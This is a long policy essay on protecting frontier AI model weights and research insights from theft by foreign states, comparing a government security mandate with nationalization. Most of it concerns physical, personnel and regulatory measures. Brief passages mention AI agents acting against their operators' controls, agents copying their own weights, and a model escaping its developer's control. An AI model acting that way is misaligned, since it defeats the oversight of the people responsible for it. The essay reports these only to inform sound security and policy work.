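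They are also unsure whether anyone can reliably screen for malicious data. The best current methods do not stop a sophisticated attacker. The draft requires labs to isolate outside data and fund research, but it concedes that this part of the defence needs a scientific breakthrough that may not come. A takeover would not solve this, because a state-owned lab would have the same screening methods.

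Their other main doubt is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. The draft sorts employees into five tiers by how much damage they could do, but it describes the scheme as an approximation of government clearances.

Under the draft, a lab's own security chief or site security manager certifies that its buildings meet the standard. In the appendix, Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides real assurance compared with government accreditation, which matters a good deal for a mandate. There is good reason to doubt that it does, since whoever signs the certificate works for the company that would have to pay for repairs or stop work.

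Some better equipment is available only with the state's cooperation. The NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the draft's minimum, and the government has a programme of trusted chip suppliers. Private companies can use both if they work as government contractors, so a lab would not have to be nationalized to get access.

The Task Force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft therefore deals with buildings, chips and suppliers, which take years. A lab that has these in place can add the faster measures later. The date is close to RAND's rough estimate of five years from 2024. But a voluntary group set the target, and the appendix lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

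The six-month activation time, though an achievement, is also a weakness, because a lab that waited until it had a dangerous model before switching on SL5 would leave that model less protected for half a year. A mandate would therefore have to require labs to make the slow preparations well in advance and to activate SL5 before they finished training the model. The draft lets each lab decide which of its models are capable enough to need SL5, and a mandate would probably have to take that decision away from the lab.

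#### A public building programme

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed that the government pay for much of the missing work. The proposal, from people who worked on RAND's scale, describes a two-to-three-year national security sprint led from the White House. Research agencies would develop tools to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended. The government would also share technology for protecting chips, some of which it has so far kept to itself.

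The largest item is a set of SL5 data centres. IFP says that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. It wants a feasibility study first, then small pilot sites that could run models but not do their main training. The pilots would also give labs somewhere to put a model whose dangers were discovered only after training. Full-scale construction would follow at a cost of "tens of billions". IFP doesn't break this down, so the figure indicates only the general scale.

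The government would own these data centres, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A lab could rent space and keep its own shareholders, managers and research plans, so this would not be nationalization. But the state would control access to the data centres, and could put a lab under great pressure by threatening to shut it out. IFP argues for state involvement mainly because private companies are unlikely to build the data centres alone. Competition discourages them from spending heavily on security, as Aschenbrenner also argued, and a company bears only part of the damage if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model. Public money could help with both problems.

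### Guarding ideas as well as files

An SL5 enclave protects model weights, which are a large file in a known place, but a lab's research knowledge is spread across code, messages, slides and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to these algorithmic insights, drawing on a 2025 workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. They counted 44 ways to steal insights. Most are also ways to steal weights, but six are specific to knowledge that people can overhear, read off a screen or remember. These six include drawing an employee into revealing something and learning secrets from former employees.

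The experts were most worried about spying through people. Employees can unintentionally give away valuable ideas at conferences and parties, and technical barriers cannot prevent that. Even the least capable class of attacker could plausibly use some of the 44 methods, because those methods depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The main defence is compartmentalization, dividing the research so that each person knows only the part they need. At the second of the five levels for insights, teams stop sharing sensitive work with the whole company. At the third, the lab creates formal compartments with lists of who may enter each one. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so even a planted employee with high-level computer privileges should be able to reach only one. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

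Dividing knowledge among researchers limits what a single spy can learn, but it also hinders discovery. A researcher who knows about both training data and chip design may see an improvement that neither specialist would see alone, so keeping the two subjects apart may mean that nobody has the idea.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that intelligence experts mostly considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against states, while some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. The intelligence experts probably know more about what states can do, but they have mostly worked in organisations that can accept slower work. The two groups disagreed much less about the need for compartmentalisation and careful attention to staff.

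Aschenbrenner thought insights needed protection before weights did. If he is right, a standard that covered only the weights would leave the more urgent problem unsolved. The SL5 draft does cover research and software, but its most distinctive measure, the cap on outgoing data, is designed to protect large files. To keep insights from a foreign state as well, a mandate would have to control much more of how people work, and some researchers might leave rather than accept it. A state-owned lab would face the same choice between protecting ideas and letting researchers share them.

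### The cost in research speed and customer service

Under the SL5 draft, researchers could no longer change code beside a running model and see the result immediately, because each change would first have to be tested and signed. They could not look something up online from the same machine, download a public software library without screening, or join a video call from a protected room. Anyone who needed access to an enclave would have to work at an approved site with a second authorized person present.

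The strictest protection for insights would affect people's private lives too. At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships, and reviews of what staff publish. The fifth level bans remote work on protected insights and may involve living quarters on site. Many AI researchers could easily change jobs, so strict rules might drive away some of the people whose knowledge a lab was trying to protect.

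No one knows how much these rules would slow research. The experts in both RAND studies disagreed widely about whether the benefits justified the lost productivity. A lab could find out more by having one team work under enclave rules for several months and comparing its progress with that of a similar team without them. The slowdown might shrink as models take over more of the research. Models can run all day inside a sealed network, and windowless rooms or limits on phones and conference travel would not slow them down. Their work would still have to wait for tests, signatures and incoming data.

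The effect on customer service is clearer. The public cannot reach any machine in the SL5 network, so a lab could not sell online access to a model inside it as it does now. Nevo and colleagues likewise concluded in 2024 that nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. A lab could keep its best model for internal research and sell weaker ones from ordinary data centres, but it would lose income from the product customers pay most for and might find it harder to raise money for the next model.

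Nevo and colleagues recommend developing hardware that might ease this conflict. Companies already use sealed devices that carry out operations with a secret key without releasing it. A similar device for AI would hold the weights and answer questions, with no way to copy the weights out. That would make it safer to offer a powerful model to the public, though customers could still distil it by training another model on its answers. The device needs further research and development before a lab could rely on it.

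Most of these burdens come from the security measures themselves and would fall on any owner. A nationalized lab would also have to keep its researchers off the internet and could not safely sell access to its best model. The lost revenue might be easier to bear because taxpayers could cover it, but the state could also compensate a private lab, for instance by paying for secure buildings or buying some of its research.

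### Where the labs stand

The public evidence about labs' present security consists mostly of company policies, interviews and outside judgements. It shows fairly clearly that the labs are below SL5. The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 implies this, and IFP says that the necessary facilities do not exist. It is harder to tell how far below SL5 the labs are.

Anthropic has published detailed plans, though it does not use RAND's scale in its main commitments. In its original 2023 policy, it promised stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the weights, if a model passed certain capability thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the third version commits the company to at least its "ASL-3" protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale and covers misuse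 of a model as well as theft, so the shared number does not make it equivalent to RAND's SL3.

For stronger security, Anthropic relies more on goals than on promises. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it writes that it will need to "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in several areas, and lists protection against theft and sabotage first. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched the ambitious research projects planned in the roadmap and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that such "public goals" do not bind the company. That is fair, although outsiders can at least see when the company misses a published goal.

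The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also provides for outside review of the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses how dangerous its systems are given its protections. A reviewer who can examine those protections provides better evidence than the company's own description, but even a careful review is no substitute for testing them with a realistic attack by a government team.

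IFP criticized two other leading labs. It found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection, which is not meant to stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. It found that OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. IFP based both judgements on earlier versions of the companies' safety frameworks, so they are poor evidence of what either lab does now. They also concern only what the companies had promised, and a lab may do more than it promises.

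The two RAND studies give a rough idea of ordinary practice. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed urgent measures, such as keeping the weights in fewer places and giving fewer people access, most of which a lab could complete in about a year. They found that frontier labs had not yet fully implemented them. Two years later Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most frontier developers might already be following the practices in the lower levels for insights. They were tentative because they were describing common industry practice and had not inspected the labs.

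This evidence does not show whether a particular lab is nearer to SL2, SL3 or SL4. To find out, someone would have to inspect the lab and test its defences, and under a voluntary policy the company decides how much of that to allow. The company can also change the policy without anyone else's permission, as Anthropic did each time it revised its own between version 1.0 in September 2023 and version 3.4 in July 2026.

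## How a security standard is made binding on private labs

A company can rewrite its security policy whenever it likes. Under a mandate, someone outside the company sets the standard, checks whether the lab meets it, and penalizes the lab if it doesn't. American regulators already regulate nuclear plants, chemical plants and hospitals this way. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, studies these schemes to see what would carry over to AI labs.

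### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues say they compared seven American schemes, but they list eight, which cover chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, classified information held by contractors, other sensitive defence data, cloud services sold to the government, health records and payment cards. They also read the academic and official literature, and between January and March 2025 they interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

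They acknowledge that little public data exists on how secure the regulated organisations were, so they could not establish which schemes gave the best protection. They also spoke to relatively few current lab employees. Their study is therefore a better guide to what makes companies follow rules than to what keeps spies out.

They conclude that a scheme needs four elements: institutional capacity, security requirements, verification and enforcement. Where one element was weak, more organisations failed to meet the requirements.

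Institutional capacity means an overseer with legal powers, money and skilled staff. NERC, an industry body, ran voluntary standards for the electric grid for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress did not give NERC the power to penalize those companies until 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The office that enforces the health-records law has legal power but too few staff. Its investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while the law covered more than a million organisations, or roughly 17,000 per investigator.

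Security requirements can prescribe specific measures or only the result. Contractors who hold classified information follow detailed procedures, which one security manager found easier to understand because they left so little to interpretation. Chemical plants had to meet 18 objectives, such as deterring theft, but chose how to meet them. Setting only objectives suits sites that differ from one another. A rule that every site must have a fence makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where locks on one building would improve security more. But a company that chooses its own measures may pick cheap and inadequate ones, so the regulator has to judge each plan.

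A rule for AI labs would probably have to combine a required result with specific measures. The result could be that a leading state intelligence service is very unlikely to succeed in copying the model weights. The measures could be the few that every lab needs, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data.

The evidence is clearest on verification. The health department at first relied on organisations' self-assessments, and when it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multi-factor login, a measure that RAND's security scale places at its lowest level. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract. AI labs still largely vouch for their own security. Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers'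 claims about safety and security are accurate.

Governments enforce these standards with fines, by withdrawing benefits such as licences or contracts, and by publicizing violations. Anyone who deliberately mishandles classified information can also go to prison. Each of these penalties gives managers a reason not to save money by neglecting security.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to apply these lessons to AI. Under the strictest, Congress requires every developer of high-risk models to meet security standards. A milder version requires this only of developers that want to sell to federal agencies. Under an industry scheme, labs set standards together and certify one another through outside auditors. Under the loosest option, each lab decides on its own security, and the government offers help such as threat information and test attacks. The researchers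 rated each option as follows.

| Option | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements about how each scheme would work, since the researchers had no security outcomes to measure. The "high" rating for government enforcement means that the law could require every lab concerned to protect itself against state attackers. The rating does not cover whether the labs would achieve that protection.

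Covering every lab matters a great deal, because a foreign state needs to steal from only one. Suppose five labs have models of similar quality and each faces a five percent annual risk of theft. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses its model in a given year is about 23 percent. If one of the five stays outside the scheme and faces a 50 percent risk, that chance rises to about 59 percent, even though the risk at the other four is still five percent.

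If security standards are tied to federal contracts, a lab that finds them too burdensome can give up the government's business. Anthropic showed that a leading lab will sometimes risk losing that business when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Industry certification gives a reluctant lab even less reason to join. Of the four options, only government-enforced standards could plausibly substitute for nationalization.

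The voluntary options can still help prepare for a binding standard. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends a small pilot of secure facilities for running models, to find out what advanced protection costs and whether it works. The results would make it much easier for a regulator to write a rule that labs could follow. The paper also recommends that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and their data centres.

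### One lab under a government-enforced scheme

Larkfield is an imaginary lab preparing to train a frontier model. The steps below come from RAND's outline of a government-enforced scheme, but Larkfield's problems and the figures attached to them are invented.

Larkfield registers the model with a new AI Safety and Security Institute inside the Commerce Department and submits an assessment of its own defences. The institute then places the model in a risk tier. RAND's outline bases the tiers on how much computation is used in training, which a regulator can estimate before anyone knows what the model can do. Larkfield's model is in the top tier, so the lab has to plan for state attackers.

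Larkfield then submits a security plan that explains where the weights will be, who can reach them and how it would notice a theft. The institute's reviewers see that 300 employees would have access and ask why. Larkfield cannot justify the number and reduces it to 40. The institute approves the revised plan and sends inspectors to check that the building matches it. The plan requires two people in the server room at all times, but the inspectors find from the door records that a technician was alone there on eleven nights.

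After approval, Larkfield submits quarterly risk reports and reports any incident when it happens. Its employees can also go directly to the institute, with legal protection against retaliation. An engineer like the former OpenAI researcher who told Harris and Harris about two neglected flaws would have somewhere to report such flaws.

Then a government team tests the lab's security by attacking it. Starting from a contractor's stolen password, the team reaches the stored weights in nine days. Larkfield had passed its audit, but the paperwork hadn't revealed this weakness. The institute orders a correction plan with a deadline of 60 days.

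Suppose fixing the flaw by the deadline would delay a Larkfield product and cost the company $400 million. Whether Larkfield obeys may depend on the size of the fine. California's frontier AI law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which Larkfield could treat as a minor expense. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House, would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Over 60 days, the lower rate would total $120 million, still less than the cost of fixing the flaw. The higher rate would total $1.2 billion, so Larkfield would fix it.

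If Larkfield still refused, the institute could suspend its operations. Taking a chatbot offline would protect the public from it but leave the weights on the same servers, with the same flaw, where they could still be stolen. To prevent theft, the institute would have to order Larkfield to disconnect those servers, move the weights somewhere safer, or stop training until it had done one or the other.

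Suspension deprives customers of a service they depend on, so a regulator with no milder penalty may end up doing nothing. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. That disruption is a good reason for RAND's gradual sequence, in which a lab gets a deadline, then a fine, and only then a suspension.

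RAND's outline also includes publishing the names of labs that fail. In most industries this is inexpensive and effective, but naming an AI lab could help a foreign intelligence service choose which one to attack. A sensible institute would probably announce a failure only after the lab had fixed the flaw.

### What requires an act of Congress

Mitch and colleagues base the government-enforced scheme on new legislation, and the Larkfield walkthrough shows why. Congress would have to create and fund the institute and give it the power to make every developer register, admit inspectors, submit to test attacks, pay fines and stop work. An agency cannot give itself that power over a company that doesn't sell to it.

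The president can take some of the steps needed to make a security standard binding without Congress. NIST, the government's standards agency, can write the standard. The NSA can test a lab that agrees to be tested. The White House can tell agencies to buy only from labs that accept security plans and audits, and an agency can cancel the contract of a lab that breaks its terms. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to the companies as a business decision.

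Presidential action is quicker than a statute but easier to undo. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report, among other things, how they protected their weights. President Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). A lab deciding whether to spend years on a secure data centre needs some confidence that the rule will still apply under the next president.

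Statutes can also lapse. The legal authority for the chemical plant scheme expired in 2023, and Mitch and colleagues note that the responsible agency can no longer enforce the scheme. A lasting mandate should therefore have no expiry date, or one distant enough that Congress doesn't let it lapse through inattention.

The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for a law. From January, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that a bill needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. Democrats would therefore need four Republican senators to pass a bill, but eleven senators and about 31 representatives to override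 President Trump. Wiblin thinks it would be very hard to win that many Republican votes for a broad AI law. He is more hopeful about a law to prevent theft, since nobody in Congress likes the idea of China stealing American weights, and suggests requiring companies to secure their weights before they train more powerful models.

Congress could also put a security mandate into the annual defence bill, which it nearly always passes. Lau and colleagues describe a push by both parties to attach limits on chip exports to the bill for 2027. Those limits would keep chips away from China and would not directly improve security at American labs, but a security mandate could be attached to the bill in the same way.

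### Rules in force or adopted by December 2026

| Rule | What it asks for on security | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "An adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | Binding; requires protection but does not define the level |
| EU code of practice | Signatories name the attackers they plan to withstand, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state | Voluntary to sign; sets a minimum goal |
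| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework, which covers how they secure unreleased weights, and follow it | Binding; requires a published policy |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California, from 1 January 2027 | Binding once in force; requires a published policy |
| US defence authorization act for 2026 | The Pentagon writes a security framework for the AI it buys and puts it into contracts | Binds contractors only; leaves the level to the Pentagon |
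| US order of 2 June 2026 | Developers may give the government early access to new models | Voluntary; sets no protection level |
| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary; sets no protection level |

None of these rules obliges every American frontier lab to withstand a state attacker. The European rules come closest. They apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to three percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act requires only "adequate" security, and a company can argue for a modest reading of that word. The code of practice, which a company can use to show that it complies with the Act, is more specific. Its signatories must also plan for any other attackers they expect, which ought to include foreign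 states, but each company decides that for itself.

SB 53 is weak in a different way because it penalizes a developer for breaking its own published framework, so a lab can limit its liability by promising little. Most leading developers already had safety policies before the law. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, analysed twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that weight security was a common element. The law improves on this because a lab can no longer quietly ignore what it has published. But the fine is small, since SB 53's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of revenue.

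Under the order of 2 June, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the order rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it when he wrote in mid-October. A government has good reason to keep some security requirements secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But because the whole framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it covers protection against theft or only what the models can do.

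Companies also influenced how demanding the order was. Trump had planned to sign an almost identical version in May with a 90-day review. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him to argue that the review would slow American labs in their competition with China. They would make the same argument against any security mandate.

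On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes their advice to restrict agents' ability to copy weights and to give agents as little access as possible. These measures are aimed at misbehaving models, but several would also hinder someone trying to steal weights.

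### The proposals before Congress

Most of the bills now in Congress would regulate when a lab may release a model. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the NSA access before release. MeriTalk describes a 30-day review of whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The lab could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations. The government would learn from the review how dangerous a stolen copy would be. But the finished weights are on the lab's servers before the review begins, and a spy may already have taken them by then.

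The AI Kill Switch Act leaves a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers systems offered to other parties, so a lab could keep its best model for internal research and stay outside the law. Those are the models Aschenbrenner most feared losing. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A judge might well find that weak security at a lab did not meet that test.

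Other proposals could become security mandates if their drafters added a required level of protection against theft. In September ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards that the government would set and independent auditors would check. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were then working on a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Senator Maria Cantwell wants NIST to write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and wants an independent audit before release (Crowell & Moring, *Proposed AI Governance Framework*, 2026).

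An unsigned proposal that circulated in Washington in November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), addresses theft directly. Government agencies would spend six months writing a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level, similar to the scales for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Federal examiners would work permanently inside the leading labs, as they do in large banks, with full access to buildings and models. While a lab was still building a model, the examiners would test whether the safeguards protected it from theft and misuse. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

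The permanent examiners are the best part of the proposal. Because they work at the lab every day, they will notice lapses, such as a door propped open, that the lab would have time to fix before a twice-yearly inspection. But the framework is vague about what happens after they find a problem. Its section on consequences is mainly about AI for military and intelligence missions, and it doesn't give examiners a clear power to stop work at a lab that ignores them.

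The hazard scale could also underrate the model that a rival state would most want to steal. Its levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a model that was superb at AI research, and therefore the most valuable to a rival, might rank low if it was no better than its predecessors at making weapons. A scale designed to prevent theft would have to measure how much a foreign state could gain from a model as well as how much harm the model could do.

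### Objections to a mandate

#### Compliance is not security

The most serious objection is that a lab can satisfy every rule and still lose its weights. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may treat security as a "check-the-box" exercise and stop thinking once they have ticked the last box. In the payment card industry, for example, merchants use approved scanners to show that their systems meet the standard, but researchers found that some scanners did not reliably detect known weaknesses. As a result, some businesses got certificates despite serious security flaws.

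METR (2025) has already published something similar for AI, a model framework that a company could adapt to the EU code and SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A lab could use the template to meet much of both sets of rules without making its weights any harder to steal.

The best way to prevent compliance that exists only on paper is to require labs to pass a simulated attack as well as an audit. A team that tries to steal the model weights tests the lab's actual defenses, which may be weak even when its paperwork is in order. RAND's government-enforced scheme includes these tests, and its ratings would be hard to believe without them.

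If testers fail to break in, the lab has shown only that it can resist an effort much smaller than a top attacker's. Twenty testers working for six weeks put in a little over two years of labour, while RAND's top class of attacker has about 1,000 people for several years, or at least 2,000 years of labour. Testers can make up some of the difference by starting further inside. The lab could give them an ordinary employee's account, or have them start as if the outer network had already been breached. That skips the years a real attacker might spend getting to the same point.

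Passing even a hard test does not prove that a lab could stop a top-priority operation. But a government that owned the lab would have to rely on the same tests to find out whether its defences worked.

#### Regulators lack the skill

CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that assesses frontier models, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The most capable attackers RAND describes could spend a hundred times CAISSI's annual budget on a single operation. Another discouraging case from Mitch and colleagues is the office that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, which fell so far behind that some agencies used uncertified services instead.

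But those schemes had to cover a great many companies, and very few companies train frontier models. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposed federal rules would cover a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If a dozen companies met that test, the 60 investigators who were far too few for a million health organisations would be enough to assign five to each lab. Five good people at each lab could do serious work, especially if the NSA carried out the test attacks.

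Government examiners would be difficult to hire because people who can judge an AI lab's defences can earn far more by working for the lab. Examiners who hope to work there later may also be reluctant to antagonise it. Outside auditors can do some of the reviews, though Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviewers.

Political pressure is another danger. The Associated Press reports that White House officials recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to them informally, and critics fear that its findings could be softened to please the industry. A regulator can partly protect inspectors with fixed terms and published procedures. A takeover would need more skilled officials than a mandate, because the state would have to run the lab's defences as well as check them, and a government that cannot find 60 competent inspectors seems unlikely to find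 the staff for a whole lab. A takeover would also give the same politicians more direct control of the lab.

#### Rules age

Federal officials went more than ten years without updating their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. AI changes much faster than chemical plants do, so a law that named particular encryption devices or chips could be out of date before the first inspection.

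A legislature can avoid much of this by putting only the goal into the law and leaving the measures to guidance that the regulator must revise, say, every year. The goal of stopping a state attacker from copying the weights would remain valid even as the defences needed to meet it went out of date.

The threshold that determines which labs must comply can also become outdated. Suppose a law covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, then after two years a lab could match the original model with an eighth of the computation, or about 1.25 × 10²⁵, and have no legal duty to protect the new one. This gap matters a great deal if the model can still do something dangerous, though less if newer models have left little demand for it. The regulator therefore needs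 the power to lower the threshold or to cover models based on their capabilities.

Frequent revision can also delay the construction of secure data centres. They take years to build, and a lab that expects the rules to change may put off starting. Guidance on software and procedures can change every year without causing this problem, but requirements for buildings and chips need to stay stable for much longer.

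#### Costs favour large firms

Security has large fixed costs. If a protected site costs $1 billion a year to run, that is 2 percent of revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion, and half the revenue of a lab that earns $2 billion. A strict mandate could therefore leave only two or three companies at the frontier. The largest labs would have a commercial reason to support one, and some want legislation. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI writes that governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI may be right, but the large companies' commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the details of any rule they draft.

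Mitch and colleagues recommend that security duties be proportionate to the risk and to what an organisation can manage. Small companies that build products on other people's models would face no new security duties. It is harder to justify exempting a small company that trains its own frontier model, because its weights are worth as much to a thief as a large company's, and an exemption would make it an easy target for foreign intelligence services.

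The better remedy is to share the cost. IFP's proposal for government-owned secure data centres would let a smaller lab rent protection it could not afford to build. Fist, Khan and colleagues, two of whom work at IFP, say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious labs or creating new regulatory machinery that could concentrate power in a few companies. A mandate with subsidized facilities could meet both tests. A mandate without them might easily fail the second, though a single nationalized project would concentrate power even more.

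#### Labs in lenient countries stay exposed

An American mandate does little to protect a lab in a country that has no such rule. If that lab reaches the frontier, a foreign intelligence service can steal from it instead of from the well-defended American labs. American developers could also move some of their work abroad to escape the costs.

The risk from leaving foreign labs outside an American standard depends on how far they lag behind. As long as the best models outside China are mostly American, a thief who turns to a less protected lab elsewhere gets an older or weaker model. American law can also reach some of what American companies do abroad. Congress could forbid them to store frontier weights at any site in the world that did not meet the standard. It could attach similar conditions to exports of the advanced chips that foreign labs need.

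Other governments have begun to act, though none has gone as far as RAND's strictest option. On 10 November Australia announced that it would require frontier companies operating there to maintain security controls at every stage of development, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet produced a draft law or said which companies it would cover. Britain has a much better-funded safety institute than the United States, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says the gaps in British law include the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to stop dangerous work. On 9 November the French presidency announced that seven companies had signed a joint text on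 AI safety, but its statement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Nationalizing the American labs would leave foreign labs as exposed as they are now. It would also be much harder for allies to copy than a security standard. Australia can require an American company to meet a standard before doing business there, but it cannot nationalize a lab in San Francisco.

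## Cleared staff and counterintelligence support in a private company

A law backed by large enough fines can make a lab fix a weak lock quickly. But the lab still won't know which of its engineers reports to a foreign intelligence service, and it can't lawfully tap a suspect's phone to find out. Aschenbrenner's case for government involvement relied largely on advantages the state has in this kind of work, such as intensive vetting, the threat of prison and the NSA's expertise. If the state can make these available to a private company, it has much less reason to own or run the lab.

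### How a security clearance works

A security clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust a person with classified information. The United States grants clearances at three levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The applicant fills in a form, the SF-86, which covers past homes and jobs, relatives and friends abroad, foreign travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. Lying on it is a federal crime. Investigators compare the answers with official records, and for top-secret access they also interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then consider whether the applicant seems loyal and careful, and whether a foreign intelligence service could put pressure on them. For example, a spy could offer to pay off an applicant's gambling debt, or the Chinese police could threaten an applicant's mother in Shanghai.

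The checks continue after the government grants the clearance. Mitch and colleagues describe a continuous vetting system that searches criminal, financial and terrorism-related databases for new warning signs.

A company can't simply buy clearances for its staff. An applicant must need classified information for official duties and have a US government agency as sponsor, according to RAND. For an employee of a private defence contractor, the process usually goes like this:

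1. An agency gives the company a contract that involves classified information, or a contractor that already has one brings the company in.
2. The agency or contractor sponsors the company for a clearance of its own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, looks for foreign ownership or influence and vets the senior managers.
3. The company names the employees who need classified information for the contract.
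4. DCSA investigates them and decides whom to clear.
5. Each cleared employee signs a secrecy agreement and sees only the material that his work requires.

A company needs a classified contract before its staff can get clearances, because the clearance system exists to protect the government's secrets. A frontier model's weights belong to the company, so an engineer who guards them can't get a clearance unless he also does classified work for an agency. A lab with a Pentagon contract might have fifty cleared people adapting its models for military use but no cleared people on the team that trains its next model.

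Who owns the information also affects the punishment for leaking it. The government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so an engineer who sold his employer's weights to China would be more likely to face charges of economic espionage than of leaking classified information. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove that he knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Congress could extend secrecy law to privately developed models. American law already treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even if a private company works them out, and Arnold's proposal to treat high-risk models as state secrets would do something similar for AI.

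### The private version

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sorts staff into five tiers, called sensitivity levels (SenL), based on how much access each job gives to the protected models and the systems around them.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Basic background checks, periodic criminal checks, account audits | An ordinary secrecy agreement and some monitoring |
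| SenL-3 | Deeper checks and closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Notice of travel, two-person approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians of the weights, restrictions after leaving |

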